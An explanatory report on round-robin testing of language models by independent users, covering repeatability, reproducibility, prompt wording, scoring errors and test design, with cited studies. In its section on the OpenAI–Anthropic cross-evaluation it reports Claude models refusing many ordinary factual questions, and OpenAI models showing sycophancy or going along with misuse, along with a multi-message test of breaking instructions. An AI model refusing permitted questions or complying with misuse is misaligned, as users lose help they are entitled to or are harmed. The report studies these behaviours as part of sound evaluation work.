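# Round-robin testing of language models by independent users

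## What a round-robin test of a language model is

In a round-robin test of a language model, several people give the same model the same tasks, each in their own words and without seeing the others' work, and then compare the results. The test measures how much the model's answers depend on who is asking, and how much they vary even when the input stays the same.

Suppose a company pays its employees' hotel bills up to 150 euros a night, and its chatbot has access to the travel rules. Ana, Ben and Carla have each stayed three nights at 170 euros a night, for a bill of 510 euros each. Ana asks how much of it she can claim, and the chatbot correctly answers 450 euros. Ben pastes in the bill and asks whether the company covers it. The chatbot says no, because the nightly rate is above the limit. Carla mentions that a colleague got a whole bill back and asks whether she will too, and the chatbot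 says she can expect 510 euros.

Three answers are not enough to show that the wording, such as Carla's remark about her colleague, caused the difference. Ana might have got Ben's answer if she had sent her question a second time. Carla's phone may run an older version of the model than Ben's computer does, or the app may keep a memory of her earlier conversations. A lenient marker might also pass Ben's answer, since the rate is over the limit. Repeating each question begins to separate these possibilities. If Ana gets 450 euros in ten tries out of ten and Carla gets 510 in nine out of ten, chance is a poor explanation, which leaves the wording and the setup. If both get a mixture of all three answers, the wording may hardly matter.

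Ana, Ben and Carla are the *testers*. The *task* is the problem they share (how much of the bill the company owes), and the *prompt* is the exact text each of them sends. A *run* is one submission of one prompt, which gives one answer. The *configuration* is everything else that affects the answer, such as the model version, settings, hidden instructions, memory and tools.

### Origin in interlaboratory testing

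Round-robin testing comes from laboratory science. Comparisons between laboratories go back more than a century, according to *Let's call a PT scheme a PT scheme!* (2022), a leaflet on the terminology of these comparisons from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry. *Ring test*, a glossary entry from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), gives "round-robin test" as a synonym and describes the procedure. A reference institute sends identical samples to a number of laboratories, which analyse them by a deadline. The institute then uses the spread of the results to judge how reliable the analytical method is and how proficient the laboratories are.

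What a round-robin test can judge depends on what the organiser holds constant. Horwitz (1994), in *Nomenclature of Interlaboratory Analytical Studies*, distinguished three designs. In a method-performance study, all laboratories follow the same written protocol, so the spread of results reflects the quality of the method. In a laboratory-performance study, each laboratory chooses its own method, and the organiser compares its result with the others or with a known value. In a material-certification study, selected laboratories use the least biased methods available to establish a value for the material. The name "round-robin" is still used, although Horwitz wanted chemists to drop it as too vague and IUPAC also advises against it in its glossary entry for *interlaboratory comparison*.

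The usual design of a round-robin test is a table. In *Conducting an Interlaboratory Study to Determine the Precision of a Test Method* (2023), a standard from the American standards body ASTM, each row is a laboratory, each column is a material, and each cell holds that laboratory's results for that material. ASTM Standardization News (2010) gives the example of eight laboratories that test five materials three times each, for a total of 120 results. The repeats within a cell show how much one laboratory's results vary, and comparing the cells in a column shows how much results differ between laboratories.

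### What changes with a language model

The same table works for language models, with testers as rows, tasks as columns, and one tester's runs on one task in each cell. The roles are harder to match, because the model is the thing under test and the tester supplies the prompt, which is part of the measuring instrument. None of Horwitz's designs fits this exactly. Testers write their own prompts, much as laboratories choose their own methods in a laboratory-performance study, but the organiser wants to evaluate the model, which corresponds to the sample sent to every laboratory. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* assigned the roles differently, with the patient descriptions as the "parts", the prompts as the "appraisers" and ChatGPT as the tool.

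The choice does not change the arithmetic, but it changes what a disagreement means. If laboratories get different results from identical samples, the method or a laboratory is at fault. A disagreement between testers may mean that the model reacted to a difference in wording that should not matter, or that a tester left out a fact the task required.

It is also harder to be sure that all testers have the same sample. A chemist can divide a stable, well-mixed material into portions, but a provider can change a hosted model between one tester's session and the next, and testers may access it through different configurations. According to NIST, the US standards agency, government AI safety institutes that tested models jointly concluded that small differences in method can have a large impact.

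Replies also vary by chance. A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In a process called *sampling*, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A single early draw can decide the whole answer, because the text that plausibly follows "Yes" differs from the text that plausibly follows "No".

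*Temperature* is a setting that makes the probabilities of the possible tokens more or less even before the software draws one. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and at a setting of 0 the software conventionally always picks that token.

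Runs often differ even at a temperature of 0, which should in principle make them identical. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools, and ran every task five times. They set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, but the agents still succeeded on some runs and failed on others at the same task. Part of the reason is that computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. On a shared server, that order can depend on how many other requests are being processed. When two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks higher. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, offer no temperature setting, so Rabanser and colleagues left those at the provider's defaults.

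*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports that repeating byte-identical requests to the same services a day later produced an agreement of 0.78, short of the 0.99 required by a plan fixed in advance. The models were rating other material rather than answering users, so the figure does not transfer directly to a round-robin test. It still suggests that a single run per tester is a poor basis for comparison.

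### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

*Repeatability* is how closely answers agree when one tester repeats the same prompt in the same configuration. *Reproducibility* is how closely they agree when different testers put the same task in their own way. Both terms come from measurement science. The International Organization for Standardization's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) treats them as two extremes. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator uses the same equipment and method in quick succession, while under reproducibility conditions the laboratory, operator and equipment change.

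ISO's definition of reproducibility, however, requires the same method, and a tester who writes a new prompt changes part of the method. The word therefore has a looser meaning for language models than it does for ISO. The international vocabulary of metrology supports this looser meaning better, because it allows different measuring systems to use different procedures (JCGM, 2012). It also uses the term "intermediate precision" for repeats in one place over a longer period. When one tester sends the same prompt again the next day, the repeat falls under intermediate precision, because the service may have changed overnight.

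The two quantities are connected. In ASTM's notation,

s_R² = s_L² + s_r²

where s_r is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, s_L is the standard deviation due to differences between laboratories, and s_R is the reproducibility standard deviation. Testers replace laboratories in the case of a language model. If Ana's own answers scatter widely, answers from ten testers will generally scatter at least as widely, and only the excess has anything to do with differences between the testers. The formula needs numbers, and ISO restricts its standard to results on a continuous scale. ASTM allows a way round this: score each result 0 or 1 and treat the average of several scores as the measurement.

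*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) draws a similar distinction between test-retest consistency, across repeated administrations, and parallel-forms equivalence, across prompts with the same meaning. Trivial changes can upset this equivalence, as in work Lin cites where models' moral judgements shifted when the label "Case 1" became "(A)". Besides paraphrasing, independent testers omit facts, add irrelevant ones and ask for different kinds of answer, as Ben and Carla did. Reproducibility in a round-robin test is therefore a more demanding measure than the prompt robustness that Rabanser and colleagues measured with five machine-written paraphrases of each task.

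Neither term implies that the answers are right. *Consistency* is agreement among the model's answers, whereas *accuracy* is closeness to the correct answer. The correct answer to the hotel question is 450 euros. A model that answers 510 euros in all five runs is perfectly consistent but always wrong. A second model answers 400, 420, 450, 480 and 500 euros. Its average is correct, but four employees out of five would claim the wrong amount. ISO defines *trueness* as the agreement between the average result and the true value. In its terms, the first model has good precision and poor trueness, and the second has the reverse. Averaging many runs would help with the second model but not the first, and it doesn't help an employee who asks only once.

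For answers that are simply right or wrong, Rabanser and colleagues compute the consistency of a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that is right in three runs out of five scores 0.04. The 510-euro model has *p* = 0 and scores 1, the maximum, as would a model that is always right, so the score is only useful alongside an accuracy figure.

*Reliability*, the broadest of these terms, is the degree to which the model keeps performing acceptably across runs, users and conditions. Rabanser and colleagues divide it into consistency, robustness to changes in the input or surroundings, predictability (whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate) and safety (how often it breaks set constraints, and how bad the consequences are). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the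 outside world or retain memory. A round-robin test most directly tests consistency and robustness to different users. It provides evidence on the rest only if the organiser asks testers to record it.

These qualities do not necessarily improve with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that across models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their tasks came from two agent benchmarks, so the results may not hold for a short factual question like Ana's.

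### How it differs from other evaluations

When a developer runs a fixed test set, one organisation chooses the tasks and writes the prompts. That makes it easy to compare this month's model with last month's, but it leaves out the variation between people that a round-robin test is meant to measure. A public benchmark has the same limitation, though outsiders can run it too. Rabanser and colleagues point out that benchmarks for agents typically report one accuracy figure from a single run in a fixed environment. These benchmarks therefore usually leave out repeatability as well.

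Leaderboards built on users' votes let people write their own prompts. On LMArena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The platform then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a single quality score and makes the chance that one beats another depend only on the difference between their scores, whoever is voting. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue that LMArena's main conceptual flaw is its use of a scoring model that treats all votes as if they came from one average person. They construct a case in which 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The leaderboard ranks the models from *a* to *f*, just as it would for a population in which everyone's favourite was *a*, *b* or *c*. A round-robin test keeps the differences between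 users that such a ranking averages away. It also gives all testers the same tasks, examines one model at a time and can score answers for correctness instead of preference.

Round-robin testers prompt the model as they ordinarily would, and a bad answer from one run is only one entry in the table. In red teaming, or adversarial search, participants instead try whatever might make the model produce harmful output, and one success counts as a finding however contrived the prompt.

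"Round-robin" also has an older meaning in sport, where every competitor plays every other. Some evaluations of language models are tournaments of this kind, and they share only the name with the tests described in this report. In such a tournament, six models would play fifteen matches, and the organiser would rank them by their wins.

### The steps of an exercise

No standard exists for round-robin testing of language models under that name. The ASTM and ISO documents supply definitions and a basic design, but for test methods that yield numbers. Some of the statistics is available from educational testing: *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for researchers who use language models to rate learners' language, treats prompt wording, model and number of runs as separate sources of variation in a score. An organiser has to put the rest together, in roughly this order:

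1. Establish what independent users might find that the developer's test set would miss.
2. Decide what the testers will share: the tasks, any fixed wording, and the model with its configuration.
3. Choose the testers and settle how many to recruit.
4. Have them run their prompts, several times each, and score all the answers by the same rules.
5. Calculate how much of the variation in the scores comes from the model and how much from its users.
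6. Investigate why testers got different results, starting with differences in configuration.
7. Report the results, along with the conditions under which they hold.

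## What independent users find that a developer's test set misses

The prompts in a developer's test set reflect their writers' vocabulary, the one or two languages they use, their assumptions about what users know, and their idea of a fair question. The developer of the hotel chatbot might ask for "the maximum reimbursement for a three-night stay at 170 euros a night". That prompt uses a term from the travel rules, gives every fact needed for the answer and asks for an amount. Ana's question is similar, but someone who knows the rules well may never think of testing a pasted bill like Ben's or a remark about a colleague like Carla's.

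Running the same prompts more often does not solve this. Suppose the chatbot answers the developer's prompt correctly in 95% of runs, but employees' own prompts in only 70%. After ten runs, the developer's estimate will probably be between 80% and 100%. After a thousand, it will be very close to 95%, which is still 25 points too high for the employees. Repetition reduces sampling error, but only prompts written by someone else can reveal the error that comes from the choice of prompt. Later testers usually find fewer new failures than the first few.

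### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

Tian (2026) measured both effects on the same models in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, an audit published that November. Tian had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rate "a human" and "an AI system" in separate prompts, from 1 to 7, on eight attributes such as creativity and reliability. Tian put each question in four wordings, or *templates*, in both English and Chinese, and sent every prompt five or eight times in June 2026.

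Repeated answers to the same prompt agreed closely, with a median intraclass correlation of 0.93 across the seven models. This statistic is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between prompts:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance between prompts and σ²_within is the variance between repeats of one prompt. The result is 1 if every repeat of a prompt gives the same number, and about 0 if two answers to one prompt differ as much as answers to two different prompts. At the median of 0.93, repeats account for only 7% of the variation. Some models were much less consistent, with Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B scoring 0.53 and 0.54.

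Tian then calculated how much higher or lower each model rated the AI system than the human on each attribute, and checked whether different templates gave the same pattern. The correlation coefficient *r* is 1 if two sets of results rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Between pairs of templates, *r* averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.34 to 0.73. At that average, one template's results would predict only about 28% of the variation in another's (0.53² ≈ 0.28).

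The figures of 0.93 and 0.53 are not directly comparable, because the first is for single ratings and the second is for differences between averaged ratings. A better comparison for 0.53 is 0.98, the correlation Tian found after calculating those differences separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered repeats.

Some conclusions depended on the template. On moral judgement, the models rated the human about 0.75 points higher with one template and the AI system about 0.9 points higher with another. Changing a single noun in the Chinese prompts could change the ratings by a similar amount. The human led on creativity by about 1.7 points when the prompts used *rénlèi* ("humans"), but by only 0.2 when they used *yí gè rén* ("a person").

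Tian reran the June prompts in September on the same models but with different hardware and software. The average results for the eight attributes correlated with the June results at 0.98. A developer with a single template could probably have replicated a result just as well without learning that it depended on the wording.

The audit only partly resembles a round-robin test. Tian wrote all four templates, so there was one tester rather than four, and the questions have no correct answer. Independent testers would also differ in what they mention, which Tian's templates held constant.

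### Members of the public and medical questions

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied what happens when users decide what to tell a model. In their randomised study, 1,298 members of the public used language models on medical scenarios, which the researchers also gave to the models alone. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models are no longer new, since the study was out by 2025, when *What's Up, Doc?*, an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, cited it.

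To explain the gap of more than 60 points, it helps to separate two kinds of failure. In a *failure of the model*, the prompt contains everything needed and the answer is still wrong, as when Ben's pasted bill shows the nightly rate and the chatbot wrongly refuses the whole claim. In a *failure of the exchange*, the user leaves out a fact that matters or misreads a good answer, as when Ben pastes only the total, or reads "up to 150 euros a night" as 150 euros for the stay. The models in the Oxford study evidently had most of the medical knowledge the scenarios required, so much of the gap must have come from failures of the exchange.

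Users are not at fault for leaving out a fact, because a model can ask for it. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested whether models do on 28 July 2026, using three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague message and reveals the danger later. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and turns out to be a diabetic who has skipped insulin, which can be life-threatening. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply already gave home-care advice. In the vomiting case, none of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medication.

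The researchers then added a hidden instruction to ask about urgency before giving advice. Premature advice disappeared in all 12 combinations, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication at the start. When the patient wrote "chest hurt", all three models began with emergency warnings and asked questions even without the instruction. A developer who tests only alarming openings would therefore miss the premature advice that a tester who plays down the symptoms would see.

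The patients were scripted, and each case ran once per model in each condition, so the counts show what can happen but don't measure how often. Without the instruction, the models corrected a patient's dangerous plan, such as going to sleep, in 8 of 9 cases.

A remark that adds no medical fact can also change a model's advice. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which some prompts mentioned family or friends who made light of the symptoms. In borderline cases, this multiplied the odds of a shift in the recommended urgency by 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most shifts were towards less urgent care. Carla's remark about her colleague is the same kind of cue. Real patients supply such cues unprompted. *What's Up, Doc?* describes users who give incomplete context, express emotion, or phrase questions in ways that may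 invite the model to agree with them.

The gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a user also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and had people answer them in conversation with one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, the accuracy of a model working alone failed to predict the accuracy of people using it, with significant differences in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. This design is close to a round-robin test, because everyone starts from a fixed set of tasks and writes their own messages. However, it measures the person and model together, so a user who already knows the answer can hide a bad reply.

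### Fixed prompts and ordinary use in the ARIA pilot

Fixed prompts can also make an application look worse than it is in ordinary use. NIST compared fixed prompts with ordinary use in a pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), described by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. NIST tested them with a fixed list of prompts, with red teaming, and with *field testing*, in which people used the applications for their own purposes.

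Annotators assessed the conversations, and the field testers also filled in a questionnaire. NIST combined the results into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score is worse. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three pairs of application and scenario:

| Application and scenario | Fixed prompts | Field testing | Field testing, shared items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip | 0.72 | 2.36 | 2.13 |
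| B, television series | 2.29 | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| C, meal | 6.30 | 2.80 | 2.84 |

The field testing score includes the users' own ratings and two annotator items that the other main score lacks. The last column therefore averages only the five items that annotators scored in both kinds of test. On those items, the differences between the scores keep the same direction, but the gap for application B shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.6. Only comparisons within a row are valid, because each row has a different application and task.

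The fixed prompts, which NIST prints in full, may explain why the results diverged. All five travel prompts are about one outing to Baltimore's Inner Harbor from Gaithersburg, Maryland, where NIST is based, and all three television prompts are about *Friends*. The eight meal prompts involve the same hamburgers and hot dogs under various conditions, including a nut allergy, coeliac disease and a request for the meat to be as raw as possible. Someone planning an ordinary dinner is unlikely to make so many awkward demands, which may be why application C scored much worse on the fixed prompts than in field testing.

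The field testers also found that application B apparently kept endings secret but became less useful as a result. A list of prompts could not have revealed this, and the application would have passed a test that counted only spoilers. The testers' answers gave it a risk score of 0 for spoilers, but 5 each for how helpful, complete and satisfying the information was.

The pilot supports using several testers, but it cannot show how much their wording mattered. Field testers chose their own series, meals and trips, so any difference between their results and those from the fixed prompts may come from the task, the wording or both. A round-robin test would have given all of them the same tasks, such as planning the same trip.

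### When two developers exchange tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, but the exercise shows what a second test author can contribute.

Claude's frequent refusals to answer stood out in OpenAI's results. OpenAI (2025) reports refusal rates of up to 70% on tests of hallucination, which means stating falsehoods as facts. For example, when asked for a short biography of the sculptor Sarah Fisher Ames, Opus 4 said it had no reliable information, while o3 wrote one. Sonnet 4 refused about a third of short factual questions on history and 81% of those on music. OpenAI's models tried to answer nearly everything, so they gave more correct answers and more false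 ones.

This is partly because OpenAI had switched off web browsing for these tests. With browsing on, the questions were almost trivial for current models, so a tester using an ordinary chatbot with search might never have seen the refusals.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It found o3 the most robust, whereas the other three models went along with misuse more often, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI writes that the weaknesses Anthropic found largely matched its own research priorities. Some of the subjects were more novel and went beyond those OpenAI prioritised internally, including whistleblowing and the categories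 "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior".

The exchange also showed that a test set can closely fit the model its author has in mind. In one OpenAI test, a user tries over several messages to make the model break an instruction. People had found those messages by probing particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word to Claude. Both Claude models did better than o3, but this is weak evidence that they are robust. OpenAI considered the result unsurprising because the prompts targeted its own models, and noted that other models may have vulnerabilities the test does not cover.

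The exercise is a loose example of round-robin testing. The two companies did not each reword a shared set of tasks, and OpenAI says it is not making exact comparisons because the companies differed in their access to and knowledge of the models. The results show that outside testers raise new questions, but not how far two testers would agree on the same question.

### Is sensitivity to wording partly a scoring error?

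In a test of resistance to harmful requests, OpenAI first found that the two Claude models scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini. After reading many of the answers, its staff attributed most of that difference to mistakes by the automatic grader, which tended to mark polite redirections as failures. Such mistakes can also create false differences between prompts.

Earlier research found that prompt wording can greatly change a model's accuracy. In *The ICL Consistency Test*, for instance, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) tried 96 prompt set-ups on LLaMA and Alpaca models, and the accuracy of the large ones ranged from below chance to 67%. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from two common scoring methods. One checks for the answer in a fixed format, so it misses correct answers that are worded differently. The other compares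 the probabilities the model assigns to the available options instead of scoring a written answer.

Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored Gemma-2 by the probability it assigned to each answer option. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When they instead had a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's answers, compare each written answer with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Switching to a judge model made little difference on the mathematics benchmark, where the conventional scoring already recognised equivalent expressions.

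This is strong evidence that crude scoring exaggerates the effect of wording on a model's average accuracy, but much weaker evidence about individual questions. People checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73% of those questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%.

An average can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model answers questions 1 to 8 out of ten correctly with one template and questions 3 to 10 correctly with another, its accuracy is 80% both times, but the results differ on four questions. Weber and colleagues had already warned that equal accuracy can hide this inconsistency. A benchmark's average doesn't show whether the model is right about the one bill that Ben or Carla cares about.

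The 73% unanimity rate is compatible with little disagreement between any two templates, since one odd answer out of 12 breaks unanimity. If each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of being the odd one out, all 12 would agree on about 73% of questions. The errors are probably less evenly spread than that, with some questions much more prone to them than others.

More recent models show the same contrast between averages and single cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. They required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) varied that format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. On an asthma emergency, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the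 correct letter in 0 of 25 runs but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. GPT-5.2 was correct in 4 runs with letters and all 25 with free answers, while two Claude models were correct every time in both formats.

Across 60 of the original study's cases and six models, however, four combinations of wording and answer format all gave an accuracy between 78.7% and 84.4%. Free-text answers were not consistently better. On the four clearest emergencies, the rate of under-triage (advice that is not urgent enough) was 17% with the original prompts and 50% when the models answered patient-style messages in free text. When the models also had to choose a letter, the rate for those same messages was 21%.

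Scoring is again part of the explanation. Every free-text answer scored as under-triage had recommended same-day care, which the judge models classified as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "now". Many answers also included advice to seek more urgent care if a particular sign appeared, which a single letter cannot express. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges classified it. Using a judge model therefore removes some scoring errors but introduces others, especially when it has to reduce nuanced advice to a category.

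The objection does not account for Tian's results. The models in that audit answered with a number, and Tian estimated that the software read 99% of responses as a human coder would, although Tian was the only coder. About 14% of responses contained no usable rating. Nearly all of these ended at the 12-token limit. Many were cut off while leading up to a rating, but others were explicit refusals. Raising the limit to 150 tokens produced no detectable systematic change in the results. The objection also does not explain the Oxford study, because better grading cannot supply symptoms that a user left out. That study compared complete scenarios with whatever members of the public chose to type.

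Sensitivity to wording also seems to depend on whether the question has a clear answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave an old model, Llama-2-7B-chat, dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should spare. Relabelling the two cases "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all of its apparent moral preferences, because it then nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer. On scenarios without a real dilemma, accuracy stayed high whatever the wording. So an organiser who includes only questions with clear answers will probably find less disagreement between testers than users would find when asking for a judgement or advice.

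## Deciding what the testers share: tasks, wording and the model

A comparison between testers means little unless the organiser knows what they had in common. If Ana, Ben and Carla ask about different trips on different versions of the chatbot, a disagreement could have many causes. But if they share everything, including the prompt, they are running the same test three times. The organiser has to decide how much of the task and its wording the testers should share, and how closely to match the model's configuration.

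### Three designs

The most controlled design gives all testers the same task materials and lets them write their own prompts. For example, everyone receives the same hotel bill and is asked to find out how much of it the company will pay. This design measures reproducibility, meaning how much the answer to one problem depends on who asks. It cannot fully separate the effect of wording from the effect of which facts testers include, because a tester who writes a curt prompt may also leave out the nightly rate. It also doesn't show whether employees would ever ask about such a bill. Testers will probably copy a phrase like "maximum reimbursement" if they see it in the instructions, so giving them the bill and a few plain words about the goal is safer than giving them a full description of the problem.

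Alternatively, testers can share a goal and supply their own examples. All of them check whether the chatbot applies the nightly limit correctly, but Ana might use one night at 140 euros and Ben a week at mixed rates. The organiser learns whether the model can handle the range of cases that different people think of. When an answer is wrong, the example may have been harder or the prompt worse, and the organiser cannot tell which from the scores alone. Someone also has to work out the correct answer to every example, preferably before seeing the model's. This design suits an organiser whose own examples may be too narrow, like the travel prompts about a single outing in NIST's pilot, or whose testers have confidential material they cannot share.

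In free use, testers bring whatever questions they have and keep a record of the answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a large public example, a French government website that collects people's own French-language prompts and their preferences between models' answers. Free use shows which problems come up in practice, including some the organiser had not considered. But it cannot separate the effects of tester, task and wording, so a tester who reports no failures may have had a good model, been good at prompting or asked easy questions. Free use is most valuable early on, before anyone knows which tasks belong in the test.

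### Crossed and nested designs

In a *crossed* design, every tester handles every task. In a *nested* design, each tester has tasks of their own. Shared materials allow a crossed design, whereas testers' own examples and free use produce nested ones. The difference shows up in a small invented table, where each number is how many of five runs gave a correct answer:

| Tester | Hotel bill | Taxi fare | Lost receipt |
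|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Everyone finds the taxi fare easy and the lost receipt hard. Only the hotel bill depends heavily on who asks, so the organiser should compare the prompts for that task.

If the design had been nested, with Ana testing only the hotel bill, Ben only the taxi fare and Carla only the lost receipt, their scores would have been 5, 5 and 0. Carla would have looked like a poor prompter, and nobody would have discovered Ben's trouble with the hotel bill. Using several tasks per tester reduces this problem if the organiser randomly assigns them, because easy and hard tasks then tend to balance. That balance can't be relied on when testers choose their own tasks, because people who write unusual prompts may also pick unusual problems.

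Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, tested both models on 15 questions about bird flu adapted from Reddit discussions. They used a crossed layout, putting each question in five wordings and running every wording 30 times on each model, for 2,250 answers per model. Repeating the original questions produced another 450 answers per model. The wordings were templates that told the model how to reason, for example step by step, so no independent testers took part.

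The scoring in this study can mislead anyone who copies its layout. The researchers turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the vectors were. For repeatability, they compared the 30 answers to the original question with one another. For reproducibility, they averaged the 30 vectors for each wording and compared the five averages. Mean scores were between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0.5 means no relation. GPT-5 scored significantly higher on reproducibility than on repeatability, which would suggest that rewording a question made the answers more alike. Averaging probably explains this result, because it removes most of the run-to-run variation from the reproducibility score but not from the repeatability score.

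A fair comparison matches single answers with single answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with logic problems. GPT-5 gave the same answer to an identical repeat in 93.7% of pairs, and to an equivalent version of the problem in 85.7%. Because answers differed in 6.3% of pairs even when nothing had changed, the new presentation can't account for all of the 14.3% disagreement between versions. All six models in the comparison agreed less across presentations than across repeats, by 5.9 to 11.1 percentage points.

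### A mixed design and its size

A mixed design is usually best, because each part covers a weakness of the others. The largest part is a shared core, in which all testers give the model the same tasks in their own words, so their scores can be compared. A free part lets testers add problems that the organiser missed. Finally, all testers run the same few *reference prompts*, which help to check that they are testing the same model.

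If 12 testers each write one prompt for each of 20 shared tasks and run every prompt 5 times, the core produces 12 × 20 × 5 = 1,200 answers from 240 different prompts. Each task gets 60 answers, 5 for each of its 12 wordings. Each tester collects 100 answers, which takes more than three hours at two minutes an answer.

Five runs give little evidence about any one prompt. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, points out that five identical results rule out only a chance of change above 45% per run, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. So Ana's five correct answers don't prove that her prompt is safe. The core provides stronger evidence because it pools 240 prompts, and the variance calculation can later show whether adding testers, tasks or runs would help most.

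The other two parts are smaller. If each tester contributes five of their own tasks and runs each prompt five times, the free part adds 300 answers. Four reference prompts, run five times at the start and five times at the end, add 480. The total is 1,980 answers, but one-word replies to reference prompts take little time to collect, and software can score most of them. After the opening reference prompts, testers should do the free part before the shared tasks, so that the shared tasks don't influence what they ask.

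### What to fix, record or leave free

A model's name is not enough to identify what someone tested. TAIRC's *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run* describes two hypothetical teams that send the same question to "the same model". The teams run different experiments because one calls a dated version through a programming interface (API) and saves every instruction, while the other copies the first reply from a consumer app.

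How much to standardise depends on the aim. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), in *Best Practice*, advises evaluators always to score answers by the same criteria, but to standardise prompts and settings only as strictly as their goal requires. The network, which has ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union, also recommends matching real conditions of use as far as practical. For a round-robin test, that suggests two sets of rules:

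| Part of the configuration | To isolate the effect of the prompt | To study ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Fix one dated version | Record the name shown with each answer |
| Hidden instructions | Fix one text for everyone | Leave the provider's; record as undisclosed |
| Memory and personalisation | Switch off; start a new chat for every run | Leave as the tester has them, and record |
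| Tools, such as web search | Fix the same tools, or none | Leave at the default; record when the model uses them |
| Web app, mobile app or API | Fix one, usually the API | Leave the tester's usual choice, and record |
| Host and numerical compression | Fix one named host and format | Record whatever the host discloses |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Fix where possible; record rejected settings | Leave at the default |
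| Output limit | Fix one generous limit | Leave at the default; record cut-off answers |

Even in a study of ordinary use, the organiser should record as much of the configuration as possible, because nobody can reconstruct it later. Lin says silent updates by providers are one reason others cannot replicate a study, and recommends keeping the date, settings, exact prompts and raw answers. The organiser should also record region and subscription level.

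Hidden instructions, often called a *system prompt*, reach the model before the user's message and can make comparisons between models unfair. According to *compar:IA*, open-weight models on the French site at first ran without a system prompt, while proprietary models typically came with their own. One model, Chocolatine, needed a custom system prompt to perform comparably. An API usually lets the organiser write these instructions, but it may omit the ones that an app adds, so API results may not apply to people who use the app.

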